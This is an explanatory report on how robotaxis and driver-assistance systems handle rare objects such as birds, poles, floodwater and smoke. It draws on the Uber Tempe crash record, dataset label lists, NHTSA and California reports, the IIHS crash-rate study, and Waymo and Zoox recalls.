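nuScenes has 493,322 boxes for cars, 3,016 for debris and 787 for animals, according to a data card titled *NuScenes Dataset*. Even 787 overstates the variety. The annotators labelled two frames per second in scenes 20 seconds long, so one animal that stayed in view would get 40 boxes, and the whole set could come from as few as 20 animals.

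For the scored task, Caesar and colleagues merged similar object types and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes. Animals and debris became "void", so a detector loses no points for missing them.

Waymo's list of classes for lidar points separates poles from tree trunks and vegetation. A similar distinction may have mattered in Phoenix, if the software mistook the telephone pole for a plant. In the camera images, birds have their own class, but only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists have labels that distinguish individuals, so a flock is labeled as an area of "bird" pixels without the birds being counted or tracked.

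Ten of the 28 types together make up only 0.175% of the labelled pixels, according to Yang, and birds are almost certainly among the ten. Combined, the ten types average about 4,300 of the 2.5 million pixels in an image from one of the front cameras.

Researchers sometimes shorten the list further. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) follows an established practice of converting Waymo's labels into 16 categories from Cityscapes, an older dataset whose standard list includes poles but no animals. Cost is one reason for such gaps, and *Waymo Open Dataset* (2022) attributes a shortage of this kind of data to the expense of labelling every pixel. A longer list is still possible, and *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, 2023) includes both "animal" and "pole object" as types.

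The list of classes in a published dataset is a poor guide to what robotaxis can recognise. nuTonomy reported in 2017 that its cars identified gulls correctly, yet the dataset it released two years later had a single class for all animals.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) with a safety driver at the wheel. This is the best-documented case of unstable classification contributing to a death, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published what the software had recorded.

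Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and used the class to predict where each object would go. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's past positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using those past positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted it would stay still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

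The table shows what the software recorded. The last column gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her. It is an outside calculation based on the NTSB's speeds and distances.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | 2.5 m/s² |
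| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | 4.1 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 46 m/s² |

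The radar detected Herzberg about 108 metres away, when gentle braking would have been enough to prevent the crash. The sensors kept registering her until the impact, but each time the system changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which were the best evidence of where she was going. At 1.3 metres per second, the average for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, a person covers about 4 metres in three seconds, nearly the width of a lane on that road. In the tenth of a second after a label change, the same person moves only 13 centimetres, which measurement error can easily hide.

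Even if the software had kept the woman's full history, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it several times kept the same label for long enough to use a little of that history. Each time it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the software could predict such a crossing for someone it had consistently labelled as a pedestrian.

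At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, it predicted a bicycle moving into the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around it. Stopping in time would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, the most the software was allowed to use.

The system then held off braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the driver was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

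When the one-second delay ended, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber's design didn't allow emergency braking just to soften a crash, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that when the delay began, the car could still have braked hard to lessen the impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 miles an hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

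The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the braking system on. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but the simulations suggest that a much simpler system than Uber's could have prevented her death.

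Classification was one of several failures. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on a system-safety mailing list, PBL pointed out that the design did not allow for a rule that reacts to anything on a collision course, whatever its type. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when that can't prevent a crash.

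### When the label is right but the meaning is wrong

In April 2021, Andy Weedman posted a video of his Tesla stopping in the middle of a road that had no stop sign. The car was on Autopilot and slowed from 35 miles an hour to a halt because of a large stop sign printed on a billboard, according to Futurism. The software correctly recognised the picture of a stop sign but treated it as a real one.

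Lidar can expose a picture of cyclists on the back of a van because real cyclists aren't flat. It helps less with a printed stop sign, since real stop signs are flat too. Size is a better clue. If a real sign is 0.75 metres wide and the printed one is 3 metres wide, the printed sign at 120 metres looks as big as a real one at 30. After the car drives 15 metres closer, which takes about a second at 35 miles an hour, the real sign would look twice as wide, but the printed one only a seventh wider.

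A stored map could also show no stop sign at that spot, but a car that trusted the map completely would ignore a temporary sign at roadworks. Similarly, Futurism cites Jalopnik's warning that a Tesla trained to ignore signs on billboards might start to ignore real ones.

A car can also classify an object correctly but assume the wrong shape for it. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise attributed the crash to a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data showing the correct position.

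### Adding rare types to the list

The most direct remedy is to add the missing class, as nuTonomy did with gulls. But training usually rewards software for being right on average. A model that mislabeled all ten rare classes in Waymo's images could still label more than 99.8% of the pixels correctly.

Yang's method trains one model, marks the areas where that model goes wrong, and then trains a second model with an extra penalty for mistakes in those areas. In September 2026 the resulting system ranked first on Waymo's test for labelling video. It scored 0.6075 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.5675 for the software it built on, though part of the gain came from other changes, such as averaging two models.

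The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas for each type, averaged over all types, so birds count as much as roads. It can still hide poor results for birds. If the 18 more common types averaged 0.8, the ten rare ones would average only 0.26.

Yang also found that the last stage of the original software dropped parts of objects that the first stage had labelled correctly. Yang restored those parts by merging the two stages' outputs. The last stage uses frames from the whole video, including later ones, so the system couldn't run unchanged in a moving car.

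A new class for birds is useful because it lets the software predict that they will fly away. Waymo's public label lists for lidar points and camera pixels already include poles, but a correct "pole" label would have prevented the Phoenix crash only if the software had also linked that label to a high damage score.

### Detecting objects without a type

Engineers can also train software to detect that something is there and report it as unknown. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for this built from 1,500 street scenes containing nearly 6,000 unusual objects of 34 types, including dogs and strollers. More than 90% of the objects were of types that common driving datasets leave out.

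The best standard detector had an average recall of 12.8%, where recall is the share of labelled objects a detector finds. A detector designed to report unfamiliar objects as unknown did somewhat better in some respects, but no method found the unusual objects consistently. These results are from 2022, so they don't measure how well current robotaxis do.

The way Li and colleagues collected most of their scenes shows how such a test can leave out birds and poles. Their software grouped lidar points into objects, but first it removed all points near the ground, partly to discard things like tin cans and small branches. This could also have removed a standing gull, which isn't much taller than a tin can. The software then used camera images to discard background objects, including poles, so it could have removed a telephone pole in the middle of an alley. People checked the results and added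 objects the software had missed, but only in the scenes they had selected.

Even when detection works, the planner needs a rule for objects the car can't classify. Uber's software put them in a class called "other" and assumed that anything in it would stay still. nuTonomy's cars slowed down for objects they didn't recognise, which is the right response to a pole but also made them stop for gulls.

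### Predicting occupied space

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the chance that each one contains something, now and over the next few seconds, without assigning it a class. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mentions UniAD, a research system that includes occupancy prediction among its steps.

This suits poles well. If cells are half a metre on each side, the lowest 3 metres of a pole fill a column of at least six cells, which stay occupied in every frame. If the planner may not drive through occupied cells, it doesn't matter whether the software would call the object a pole, a trunk or nothing. Such a system could also cope with the bent bollard that an Uber test car hit before the Tempe crash, because it would register the bollard's actual position, partly in the car's lane.

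Tracking occupied cells would also have avoided one of the failures in Tempe, where the software discarded an object's past motion when its label changed. Software can estimate how the contents of each cell are moving without giving them a label.

Birds are harder. In the earlier example of twelve gulls in a row with 30-centimetre gaps, every half-metre cell along the row contains part of a bird, so the flock becomes a solid barrier 8.5 metres wide, much like the single large object that clustering produces. Smaller cells would reveal the gaps, but a car can't fit through them. Because the birds are standing still, a forecast based only on their motion predicts that the cells will stay occupied, and the car stops. A neural network could learn from video that cells with gulls in them tend to empty as a car approaches, but it would then be recognising gulls, even without a class for them.

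A ban on driving through occupied cells would also stop the car for weeds, drifting plastic bags and steam. To make exceptions, engineers have to have the car estimate the harm from hitting an object, and an error in that estimate could send the car into a pole again.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. Its training data may include many descriptions of gulls taking off and of utility poles set firmly in the ground, even if neither is one of the car's classes. In principle, the model could help the car by predicting that the birds will leave and that the pole won't give way.

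Xu and colleagues at Waymo published a test that includes such models. They used fixed rules and Google's Gemini model to search 6.4 million miles of driving for rare situations, and people then reviewed the results. About 0.03% of the driving remained. The dataset has 4,021 segments and puts animals on the road in the same category as debris. One example scene shows a flock of birds, and Xu and colleagues point out that the time until a collision is hard to measure for such an "amorphous" obstacle.

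They therefore score the car's planned path rather than its list of objects. For each scene, human raters give up to 10 points to each of three possible paths, deducting 2 points for a safety problem and 1 for unnecessary braking. A model whose path stays close enough to a rated path gets that path's points. If it strays further, it gets fewer points, down to a minimum of 4.

| Model | Kind | Score |
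|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Vision-language | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Vision-language | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Vision-language | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small network | 7.54 |

Diffusion models start with a random path and refine it step by step. Poutine, a vision-language model, has the best score, but another vision-language model barely beats the small network, which has no language ability. Poutine's lead may be partly due to its training, which directly rewarded high scores on this measure. The scores also average results across all kinds of scenes, so a model could handle birds badly and still rank well.

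Low image resolution is a practical obstacle. Waymo's baseline for the test, a simplified version of a larger model, shrinks the images from all eight cameras into a single picture of 768 by 768 pixels. A gull 30 metres away would cover about six pixels in that picture, compared with about 1,500 in the 17-megapixel camera image described earlier. The baseline also uses no earlier frames, so it can't detect whether those six pixels are moving. Fine-tuning a model of this type on the rare scenes raised its score on a separate internal test only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

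Some vision-language models, including Poutine, write out their reasoning before they choose a path. That takes time, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres every second. Models can search old recordings without that time pressure. Xu and colleagues used Gemini to find scenes with particular rare objects in Waymo's driving logs, and engineers can use such scenes to train the faster software that runs in the car.

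## How common and how harmful are these errors?

No public record shows how often self-driving cars stop for nothing, misjudge an obstacle or take an absurd route. Federal crash reports and California's disengagement reports come closest, but the companies write both and don't have to include many of these errors in either.

### Which errors companies must report

The crash reporting rules under the Standing General Order (SGO) changed on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact involving a car that was driving itself. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.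 Below that amount, the company still has to report the crash if its car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

This last rule treats poles and birds differently. The company must report a crash if its robotaxi dents its bumper on a pole, but can leave the crash out if the robotaxi brakes for a pigeon and is hit from behind, causing $800 of damage. Since June 2025, the data has therefore been more likely to omit a minor crash after a needless stop than a minor crash with a pole.

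An event without an impact isn't a crash under the order, so Waymo didn't have to report Johns's laps of the parking lot. A company also doesn't have to report a test driver's whiplash if the car brakes hard but touches nothing. The companies have some of the missing data, since Zoox gave NHTSA records of hard braking when asked.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have driven more miles. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the programme but objects to these redactions. Tesla used to withhold most of its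 crash descriptions. It has since updated its report on a car that backed into a wooden pole in Austin, solely to make the description public.

### Why a search for "pole" isn't enough

Nobody seems to have published a count of the crash reports that mention birds, poles or bollards. Searching the descriptions for those three words would be a start, but "pole" alone shows how much reading would still be necessary:

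- In NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794* (2024), it is the utility pole in the Phoenix alley.
- In NHTSA's *Report 13781-13645* (2026), it is the one that the Tesla reversed into.
- In NHTSA's *Report 30270-5318* (2023), a Waymo leaving a San Francisco parking lot at 2 miles an hour hit a chain between a road sign and a temporary pole, and the sign fell over.
- In NHTSA's *Report 30270-10663* (2025), the pole was the cargo of a lorry that a Waymo was trying to pass.

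Even without false matches like the lorry, the count would be a minimum, because it would miss crashes with redacted descriptions, crashes recorded only as involving a "fixed object", and every stop or near miss that didn't lead to a reportable crash.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions for *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They classed only nine of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 as collisions with fixed objects. But Waymo's recall covered 16 collisions with gates and chains alone in that period. The researchers' count is probably lower because they excluded some incidents, including 88 away from public roads and 76 that they didn't consider crashes, such as a parking gate's arm striking a car.

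### What California's test drivers report

Disengagement reports don't require a crash, so they can include needless stops that are never reported to NHTSA. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) analysed 14,778 such reports from 2022 and 2023 and attributed 24% to prediction, 21% to planning and 17% to perception. Inaccurate object detection, which is part of perception, made up 12%.

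These shares depend heavily on which companies filed reports. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Prediction problems accounted for 60% of Apple's 2023 reports, and these made up about 1,900 of the 1,980 prediction cases from all companies that year. From 2022 to 2023, planning's share fell from 30% to 9% and perception's from 21% to 12%. Such large changes are hard to explain by better software alone. Khan and colleagues point out that some companies joined or left and others changed how they described the causes.

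Each company also decides what to count. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and leaves out cases where the result would have been harmless. It could easily leave out an unnecessary stop for gulls on an empty street. Most reports describe what happened in stock phrases, and only about 4% have distinct wording. In 2023, two of 6,562 disengagements happened in a parking facility, which may only mean that companies rarely tested there.

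### Do Waymos crash less than people do?

IIHS, which US car insurers fund, set out to compare driverless cars with human drivers. This is difficult mainly because people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police, while Waymo had to report even scratches to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They classed 159 of the 736 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

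Waymo's cars had those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Both figures exclude freeways. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but about 3% higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes.

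The table applies the human rates to Waymo's mileage to show how many crashes people would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo's rate compared with people's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
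| Hitting a fixed object | 1 | 7 | 85% lower | 98% lower to 9% higher |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The overall result is solid, but we can learn very little from the rows with only one or three crashes. The study also depends on judgements about descriptions that Waymo wrote. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, so its cars may have driven on easier streets. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. But they counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

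### Are robotaxis dangerous to follow?

Rear-end crashes made up 31% of 1,437 crashes involving self-driving cars and other light vehicles in a January 2026 NHTSA analysis. A car that rarely causes crashes will have a high share of crashes that other people cause, whatever its risk per mile, so the 31% figure alone isn't good evidence that odd braking surprises other drivers.

Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit ordinary cars. If odd braking were a major danger, this rate should be higher than for ordinary cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so the result is moderate evidence that odd braking is not a major danger, but it doesn't prove that Waymos are safer to follow.

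Waymo's lower rate of being hit from behind doesn't show that needless stops are harmless. If three of the 13 drivers who hit a Waymo from behind did so because it had stopped needlessly, Waymo's rate without those crashes would have been 54% below the human rate instead of 40%. Needless braking would then have raised the number of these crashes by nearly a third, even though Waymo's rate was still lower than the human one.

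The figure leaves out crashes with motorcyclists, which Teoh and colleagues put in a separate category, so crashes like the two behind Zoox cars wouldn't count as rear-end crashes here. It also leaves out crashes they judged too minor for a person to report, which made up 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes across all companies. The result doesn't apply to Zoox or Tesla because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

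### How strange errors fit with a low crash rate

Drivers who are drunk, tired, distracted or in a hurry cause enough crashes to raise the human average a lot. A robotaxi can avoid most of those crashes and still drive into a telephone pole in daylight. If Waymo's cars had hit ten more poles over the same 50 million miles, their total would have risen from 64 to 74, which is still 64% below the human figure.

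Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, gave a rough estimate that 95% of self-driving cars' accidents and disengagements happen in situations that are routine for people (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Even if he is right, the cars could have far fewer accidents overall than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues note that being safer than the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. An attentive, sober driver would be a harder standard, but their data don't allow that comparison.

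### Waymo's serious crashes

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The crashes happened between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
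| Someone ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, it was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, so odd braking probably wasn't the cause. Two others may have involved phantom braking. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. The other started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why. In a third case, which the reporter classed as unclear, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a dog and another vehicle hit it from behind.

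At three serious crashes in 100 million miles, this kind of harm would be rare. But the estimate relies on Waymo's descriptions and excludes milder crashes. Waymo reported no injuries in the two San Francisco crashes involving birds, so neither would be among the 78 crashes unless an airbag went off.

A rear-end crash with a robotaxi can still cause severe harm. In September 2025 a Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. Nothing in the published account suggests that the Waymo braked needlessly.

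A routing error like the one in Johns's case, which delayed a passenger by five minutes in a parking lot, can endanger other people on a freeway. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

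Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone or something in a way that might have been partly its fault. In January 2026, according to the NTSB, a child got out of a car near a school in Santa Monica and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. The Waymo was going 17 miles an hour, and the company says it braked to 6 before hitting the child. A reporter asked whether it should have been going more slowly so close to a school at drop-off time.

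### What the critics dispute

The critics and IIHS largely agree about the missing mileage. IIHS wants regulators to require monthly mileage figures for each location. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn't good enough" to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Liu complains that Waymo controls what it releases. He told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of self-driving safety. Waymo replied that it publishes data on its crashes and where they happen. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses his complaint because its crash data came from reports that companies must file or risk fines, but it still relied on Waymo's mileage figures and descriptions.

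Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, objects to comparisons of injuries because about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody on board. If its cars carry one person for the other half, while ordinary taxis alternate between one person and two, a Waymo carries on average a third as many people. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos in their comparison were empty. Empty cars make the 81% reduction in injury crashes look larger than it would if every car were occupied, but they don't affect the 68% reduction in all crashes.

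It is hardest to tell whether Waymos kill fewer people than human drivers do, because they have been in too few fatal crashes. By January 2026 they had been in two in 127 million miles, although Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this is a higher rate than the American average of one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, 127 million miles would bring about 1.6 deaths, with a 47% chance of two or more and a 20% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak evidence that Waymos are safer.

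Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company hasn't yet driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Waymo groups them with serious injuries, which are more common and can therefore be assessed sooner. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles. He also wants companies to restart the count after every major software update, since a new version could be much worse than the old one. Victor replied that Waymo tests each major update rigorously on the road and in simulation. Koopman's two demands are hard to meet together, because a single version would take about 11 years to reach 2 billion miles at the 15 million miles a month that Waymo was driving in late 2025.

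## Do the fixes carry over to the next unusual place?

A robotaxi company can send a fix to every car it owns within days. Several narrow faults have had no known repeats after being fixed. But Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after fixes meant to prevent both.

The table lists 12 recalls by Waymo and Zoox since June 2024, based mostly on the companies' filings with NHTSA. It leaves out Cruise's earlier recalls and one by Avride, another developer, described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026). Where a company gave no cause, the table uses the company's description of the defect.

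| Filed | Company | Trigger | Stated cause | Repair | Known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | Car hit a utility pole | Low damage score, no hard edge on the map | Software, map | None known |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | Motorcyclists hit two braking cars | Over-caution, wrong prediction | Software | None, according to Zoox |
| May 2025 | Zoox | Collision with a car in Las Vegas | Overconfident prediction above 40 mph | Software | None known |
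| May 2025 | Waymo | 16 collisions with gates and chains | Detection or response | Software | Hit a barrier arm in April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Zoox | Car moved off beside a fallen e-scooter rider | Lost track of a person lying next to it | Software | None known |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | Cars passed stopped school buses | Wrong priority, after a change to prediction | Software | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 62 needless lane crossings | Several | Two software updates | First update fixed only some |
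| May 2026 | Waymo | Car drove into a flooded road | Slowed but didn't stop | Weather limits, map | Yes, later in May |
| Jun 2026 | Waymo | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | Wrong priority, or zone not recognised | Software, remote help | Yes, from October |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox | Car entered a fire scene | Heavy smoke not detected | Software | None known |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | Unusual circumstances | No freeway trips for now | Too early to tell |
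| Nov 2026 | Waymo | Crash where police were directing traffic | Response to hand signals | Software | Too early to tell |

"None known" is weak evidence, because companies don't usually have to report a repeat unless it ends in a crash.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this was the first known case of the fault. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the bus and should move on.

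NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a media report that a Waymo had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems in December. The update gives staying stopped for the bus priority over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology.

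On 12 January 2026, after the November repair, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The repair may have worked as designed, since the car stopped and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer.

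In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also miss some incidents, such as the one on 22 September 2025, which Waymo found through its own monitoring.

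### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down, Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It then drove into the water, much as the car in Phoenix hit a pole it had detected.

The water's depth is hard to judge because cameras and lidar may detect its surface but not the road underneath. A stored map could help if it included the road's height above sea level. For example, if the mapped height is 10 metres at the water's edge and 9.4 metres at the lowest point ahead, the water is 60 centimetres deep at that point. Waymo doesn't mention such a check in its filing.

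The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It also recalled 3,791 systems while it developed a permanent repair. These restrictions seem to have been too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. SFist, summarising a CNN investigation, describes a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater.

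### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with the pole's low damage score, a car can detect cones and still drive through them if its software ranks hazards wrongly.

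Waymo's next, broader fix included software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 5 November, three of the cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

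California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then filed a new recall with no permanent repair ready, and said that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything.

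This is the clearest case of a fix that didn't carry over. The June software may still have helped, but the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly isn't public.

Waymo's other November recall concerns officers directing traffic. On 8 May an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies, cross traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Software that keeps no record of a signal once the officer is out of view would behave this way. Uber's software made a similar error in Tempe when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions.

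### Smoke at a fire

On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it out, and first responders put cones across two of the three lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

Zoox strengthened its measures to keep cars away from fires, released new software on 15 July and recalled 105 driving systems. It reported only one such event in its fleet. But in a letter to developers that month, the US Department of Transportation described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Some had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to smoke, flares or cones.

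Smoke is difficult partly because engineers also want cars to drive through harmless steam. Software that filters out every thin cloud could miss a fire engine behind one. A more general approach is to limit the car's speed so that it can stop within the distance its sensors cover. If smoke cuts that distance to 15 metres, a car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, has to stay below about 21 miles an hour. This rule should carry over well to fog and dust, because it doesn't require the software to identify the cloud.

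### What a map, a rule and a trained model can cover

A map repair covers only places that the company has mapped. The new road edges in Waymo's maps can protect its taxis from poles in any city where staff draw them to the same standard, but not from cones that a road crew has just put out.

A rule applies everywhere at once, but it needs correct inputs. Waymo's school bus fix appears to be a rule that the car stays still while the red lights flash or the stop arm is out. It should work as well in a new city as in Austin, unless the software or a remote agent wrongly decides that the signals are off. Rules can also conflict, as the rule about waiting for a bus did with the rule about not blocking it. Going from twenty rules to forty raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 190 to 780.

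Retraining a model can improve its response to scenes that nobody wrote a rule for. A model trained on more construction zones may recognise an unfamiliar arrangement of cones, but engineers have to test it to find out. Retraining can also change how the car behaves in situations it previously handled well. Waymo's August 2025 release shows how a change to prediction can cause an error at a school bus, though that change may not have involved retraining.

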